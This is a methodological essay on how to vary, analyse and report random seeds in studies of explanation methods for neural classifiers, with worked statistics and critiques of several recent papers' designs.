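In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) use a randomised search to find explanatory subgraphs. They repeated the search with several seeds to see how much its scores changed, but used only one graph network for each of their four datasets. Their method got higher fidelity than the older SubgraphX on the MUTAG molecules. That is good evidence about one MUTAG network, but retraining the network could change the ranking.

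A study can also retrain its classifiers but keep something else important fixed. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) used a larger teacher model to help train small student models that select their own rationales. They ran every experiment with ten seeds, but all ten students on a task learned from the same teacher. The spread of the ten scores shows how much students of that teacher differ. Another teacher might raise or lower all ten scores together, so a claim about this kind of teaching in general would need several teachers.

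*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) looks for the features that a graph network relies on for a whole class, such as the words that mark a paper as being about reinforcement learning. Sahoo and Mishra trained four types of network on 13 datasets with five seeds each, and each seed set both the starting weights and the data split. Varying both together suits a claim about the whole procedure, and Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible for that purpose. But when two runs disagree, nobody can tell whether the weights or the data caused it. Finding out requires a separate seed for each source.

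### Fix the rules before the first run

Researchers should write down the list of seeds before training. Dai and Goebel used 2026 to 2035 throughout. Using consecutive seeds is a good habit because the best ten of 100 secretly tried seeds would almost never be consecutive. A researcher could still try ten blocks of ten and publish the best block, but if scores are normally distributed, that would raise the mean by only about half a standard deviation of the individual scores. Publishing a dated plan beforehand is safer still.

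The plan should also name one main faithfulness score and specify whether words are masked or deleted and how many words count as the rationale. Choosing the score after seeing the results is another way of selecting them. If the explainer has settings to tune, the researcher should tune them on classifiers trained with seeds outside the study.

The plan also needs an accuracy rule for exclusions. It could exclude any classifier whose validation accuracy is less than five percentage points above the share of the most common label. The five-point margin is arbitrary, but it can't favour one explainer if it is fixed in advance. With a written rule, readers of the industrial-inspection study that replaced seed 42 would have known what counted as a degenerate network.

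A team can reasonably start with a few seeds and add more if the results are unclear, as long as it stops when the interval around the result is narrow enough. If it instead keeps adding seeds until the new explainer is significantly better, it will get a false positive much more than 5% of the time.

It's also worth checking that changing the seed changes the trained network. Sahoo and Mishra's results for one type of network on Cora, a dataset of research papers, look odd. Fidelity with ten features was 0.680 with a standard deviation of 0.000 over five seeds. The lists of the top 20 features from two seeds had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90 in one table and 1.00 in another, while the other three types of network had similarities between 0.21 and 0.33. This network may be exceptionally stable on Cora, or the seed may not have taken effect in some runs. Comparing the weights of two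 networks trained with different seeds would take seconds and show whether the seed took effect.

### Run every explainer on the same classifiers

Suppose a researcher trains three classifiers and applies a random explainer to each with three seeds. The invented faithfulness scores are:

| | Explainer seed 1 | Explainer seed 2 | Explainer seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
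| Classifier 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

This is a crossed design, because every explainer seed meets every classifier. The overall mean is 0.72. How precise that mean looks depends on what the researcher counts as an independent result:

| Analysis | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent runs | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
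| Three classifiers, using each one's mean | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.03 to 1.41 |
| Classifier 1 only | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

If we treat the nine runs as independent, the standard error halves, but the three scores from the same classifier are nearly identical. For a claim about the explainer in general, the classifier is the right unit of analysis. The resulting interval extends above 1, the highest possible score, because three classifiers provide very little information. The last row has by far the narrowest interval. A researcher who trained only the first classifier would have published 0.90 with a spread of 0.02 and seen no sign of a problem in the results.

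Let $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ again be the variances from the classifier seed and the explainer seed. With $C$ classifiers and $E$ explainer seeds for each, and independent explainer noise, the overall mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{CE}.$$

In the example, the average variance within a classifier is 0.0008, so $\sigma_E$ is about 0.03. The variance of the three classifier means is 0.077, and subtracting the explainer's share gives a $\sigma_C$ of about 0.28. The classifier seed accounts for 99% of the variance of a single run.

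These estimates also show how to divide a budget. If training a classifier costs $t$ and explaining it once costs $e$, the variance for a given budget is lowest with

$$E = \frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_C}\sqrt{\frac{t}{e}}$$

explainer seeds per classifier. Here, one explainer seed is enough even if training costs 100 times as much as explaining. If the two spreads were equal, the best number at that cost would be ten. A pilot study still needs at least two explainer seeds per classifier, because with only one it can't separate the two variances.

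Researchers comparing explainers should test them all on the same classifiers. Suppose a second explainer has mean scores of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.42 on the three classifiers. It leads the first by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02, so its average lead is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.006. If the researcher had trained three new classifiers for the second explainer and got the same scores, the standard error would have been 0.23, and a lead of 0.03 could not have been distinguished from chance. The standard error is smaller with shared classifiers because both explainers score low on the third one, and taking the difference on each classifier removes that effect.

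### How many classifier seeds

Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference between two explainers that would matter, and let each explainer's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across classifiers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study with separate classifiers for each explainer needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

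classifiers per explainer. The 16 is a rounded $2(1.96+0.84)^2 = 15.7$, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. With a spread of 0.10 and a difference of 0.05, the answer is 63 per explainer, or 126 classifiers altogether.

If both explainers run on the same classifiers and their scores have correlation $r$, the number falls to about $16(1-r)(\sigma/\delta)^2$, and every classifier serves both explainers:

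| Design | Classifiers to train |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 126 |
| Same classifiers, correlation 0 | 63 |
| Same classifiers, correlation 0.5 | 32 |
| Same classifiers, correlation 0.8 | 13 |
| Same classifiers, correlation 0.9 | 7 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many classifiers are needed when the number is small, so it would be wise to add two to each of the last few rows. Even so, pairing can make an otherwise impractical study feasible.

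For small networks, running 63 seeds may be practical anyway. Each of Sahoo and Mishra's 260 runs took less than three minutes on one graphics processor, so 63 runs for one type of network on one dataset would take about three hours.

Most studies use far fewer seeds, and the next table shows what researchers can learn from so few. Both intervals assume that scores are normally distributed, and $s$ is the observed standard deviation.

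| Classifiers | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | 0.5 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | 0.6 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | 0.7 s to 1.8 s |
| 20 | ± 0.5 s | 0.8 s to 1.5 s |

Going from three classifiers to five halves the interval for the mean, which is probably the best bargain in the whole design.

The last column shows why a small pilot study can be a poor basis for choosing the number of classifiers. If three pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula gives 63 classifiers. But the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.63, and because the formula squares it, the number needed could be anywhere from 17 to about 2,500.

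When a method collapses on some seeds, detecting a small difference can also take an impractical number of runs. The invented method that scored 0.95 on 60% of its runs and 0.25 on the rest had a standard deviation of 0.34, so detecting a difference of 0.05 without pairing would take more than 700 classifiers per explainer. For such a method, it makes more sense to estimate and report separately how often it collapses and how well it scores when it doesn't.

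### Intervals for several datasets

Agarwal and colleagues, whose argument about the best of several runs came up earlier, also worked on intervals for benchmarks with many tasks and few runs on each. They recommend a stratified bootstrap. For a study of explainers on eight datasets with five classifiers each, it works like this:

1. For each dataset, draw five of its five classifiers at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
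2. Average the scores of the drawn classifiers over all eight datasets.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

Drawing separately within each dataset keeps the datasets equally represented. The interval then shows how much the benchmark average would change with new seeds, but not with new datasets.

The method needs many tasks. With one dataset and three classifiers, there are only 27 equally likely ways to draw three classifiers with replacement. In the crossed example, the worst classifier is drawn all three times with probability 3.7%, and so is the best. Both probabilities exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest, 0.40 to 0.90. The range of three independent values from any continuous distribution contains the true median only 75% of the time, so this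 range is not a 95% interval for a typical score.

The claim a bootstrap supports also depends on what it resamples. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to describe in words the features inside another language model. Their study has no classifier to retrain, but the same question applies to the explainer's seed. Their explainer's descriptions beat GPT-5's by 4.7 points (95% interval 0.3 to 9.0) on a test of whether texts written to match a description activate the feature. They computed the interval by resampling the test features, so it doesn't account for the chance that another training seed would have produced a better or worse explainer.

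They studied that chance separately, on a different language model, and list the results for all four seeds: 78, 79, 75 and 78, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If the spread were the same in the comparison with GPT-5, including it would widen the interval to about −0.8 to 10.2, and the lead would no longer be significant. On their main measure, the share of generated sentences that strongly activate the feature, the lead of 5.9 points would still be significant after the same correction. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap addresses this problem by resampling seeds and test inputs together.

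Verma and colleagues used a simpler rule. They counted a difference between two methods only if it was more than three times the combined spread,

$$3\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two methods' standard deviations over explainer seeds. For the smallest explanations on MUTAG, one version of their method led SubgraphX by 0.041 and passed the threshold of 0.032. The other version led by 0.031 against a threshold of 0.041, and they said so. Their text gives three seeds for these spreads and their tables give five. With three, the rule would produce a false positive about 4% of the time if the noise is normal, and with five about 2%, so it is a sensible rule for explainer noise in either case. They also warn that a standard deviation from three seeds indicates only the order of magnitude, which agrees with the range of 0.5 to 6.3 in the table above.

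### Report every run

A list of the individual scores takes only one line, and a mean with a standard deviation can't replace it. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that steal a graph network by training a copy on its answers. It measured "fidelity", which is how often the copy and the original agree. This isn't a faithfulness score, but it shows the same reporting problem. For one attack on a dataset of computer products, three seeds gave 67.9 ± 45.4%. If this is the usual sample standard deviation, one copy agreed with the original on about 16% of test cases and the other two on between 88 and 100%, so no run was close to the mean. A reader can work this out only because there were three runs and no score can exceed 100%. With ten runs, the mean and standard deviation could leave a reader unable to tell that one had collapsed.

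**Collapsed runs.** Papers should use a rule fixed in advance to decide which runs collapsed, state how many did, and give the mean with and without them. If the third classifier in the crossed example failed an accuracy rule, the paper would report "0.88 on the two classifiers that trained properly, 0.72 on all three". If it was as accurate as the others, it would stay in, and the mean would be 0.72.

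Even if none of $n$ runs collapses, the true collapse rate could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 10% for thirty.

Trimmed means can hide collapses just as medians do. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, to keep a few extreme scores from dominating a benchmark average. With explainers, the extreme scores may be the most important result. If 15 of 20 runs score 0.90 and five collapse to 0.30, the interquartile mean and the median are both 0.90, while the mean is 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold, which would show the collapses clearly.

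A study should report each run's accuracy next to its faithfulness score. In Sahoo and Mishra's most stable result, all five seeds of one type of network produced exactly the same top 20 features (a Jaccard similarity of 1.00) on Squirrel, a dataset of linked Wikipedia pages. They cite this as an example of high stability. But keeping only those features gave a fidelity score of 0.200 ± 0.000, which is what a network gets on five equally weighted classes if it gives every page the same label. Removing the features didn't lower accuracy either. The networks may have collapsed. If a network's output doesn't depend on its inputs, every attribution is zero, and sorting tied zeros could return the same 20 features each time. Reporting the accuracy of all five runs would show whether the networks had collapsed.

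**Agreement between explanations.** Researchers should also compare the explanations from different seeds. When Sahoo and Mishra did this, one type of network had the study's highest fidelity score, 0.903 ± 0.053, on a dataset of computer scientists and their co-authors. The average Jaccard similarity between its seeds was 0.20, which means that two lists of 20 features had about seven in common. Some of the difference may come from the changing data split, but a reader who saw only the fidelity score would expect much more agreement.

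A measure of agreement between seeds needs a baseline. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) simulated one in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT with ten seeds each on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. For every network and explainer, they counted how often the top-ranked token was in each of the 20 positions. They then compared these counts between networks using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average distance was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. To find out how much of this could be noise, they simulated explainers that pick positions at random. The real distances were significantly larger in every case.

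The study describes the simulated distance as approximately zero, but it should be about 0.08, because two sets of 1,000 random picks never match exactly. This makes the simulation more useful than the study suggests, since a measured distance of 0.10 would be almost all noise. The study also concludes that the networks share a reproducible pattern, but the test doesn't show this, because ten networks that each favoured a different position would also pass. The study is a good model for reporting agreement but not faithfulness, because it gives only averages over runs for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

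If the explainer is random, the study also needs a second baseline, which is how well the explainer's outputs agree across repeated runs on the same classifier. Ten classifiers form 45 pairs, but each classifier appears in nine of them, so the pairs aren't independent. A confidence interval therefore has to come from resampling classifiers, not from a standard error computed over the 45 values.

**Best runs.** If a paper mentions its best run, it should also give the number of runs and the expected maximum, using one of the estimators described earlier. Nearly every paper on explanations prints a few heatmaps or highlighted sentences, and choosing the clearest ones is also selective reporting. It is fairer to show examples from the run with the median score or from the first seed on the list.

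### Checklist

Before training:

- Write down the claim and the random choices it requires the study to vary.
- List the seeds, and keep separate ones for tuning.
- Choose one main faithfulness score and define it exactly.
- Fix the accuracy rule for excluding a classifier and the rule for adding seeds.

In the paper:

- Give the accuracy and faithfulness of every run, excluded ones included.
- Give the mean and an interval that treats the classifier as the unit.
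- Compare explainers by their differences on the same classifiers.
- Count the collapsed runs.
- Report how well explanations agree across classifiers, with a baseline.
- Next to any best score, print the number of runs and the expected maximum.

### A cheaper version for large models

When each classifier takes days to train, even ten may be too many. The number of explainer seeds per classifier is the first thing to reduce. Five classifiers with one explainer seed each usually tell you more about a method than one classifier with five explainer seeds, and you can run every explainer on the same five classifiers without training more.

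Researchers can also reuse networks that others have trained. Sellam and colleagues released their 25 pre-trained BERT models, so anyone can fine-tune several of them without repeating the pre-training. Teams that train larger classifiers with several seeds could likewise publish every trained network, including the failures.

A pilot with many seeds on a smaller model can show whether an explainer tends to collapse, but the full-size model's explanations may vary by a different amount across seeds. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, explanations of the smaller, distilled encoders were more stable than those of the full-size ones, so a pilot on a small model could underestimate the variation in the large one. Freezing most of the network and training only the last layer has a similar effect, and is a fair test only if users will train the classifier that way too. Checkpoints from a single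 training run can't replace separate seeds, because they share their starting weights and most of their training history.

With three classifiers, it is better to report all three scores without an interval. A researcher who has only one classifier can still vary the explainer seed and test the explanations thoroughly, as long as the title and abstract claim only that the explainer worked on that network.
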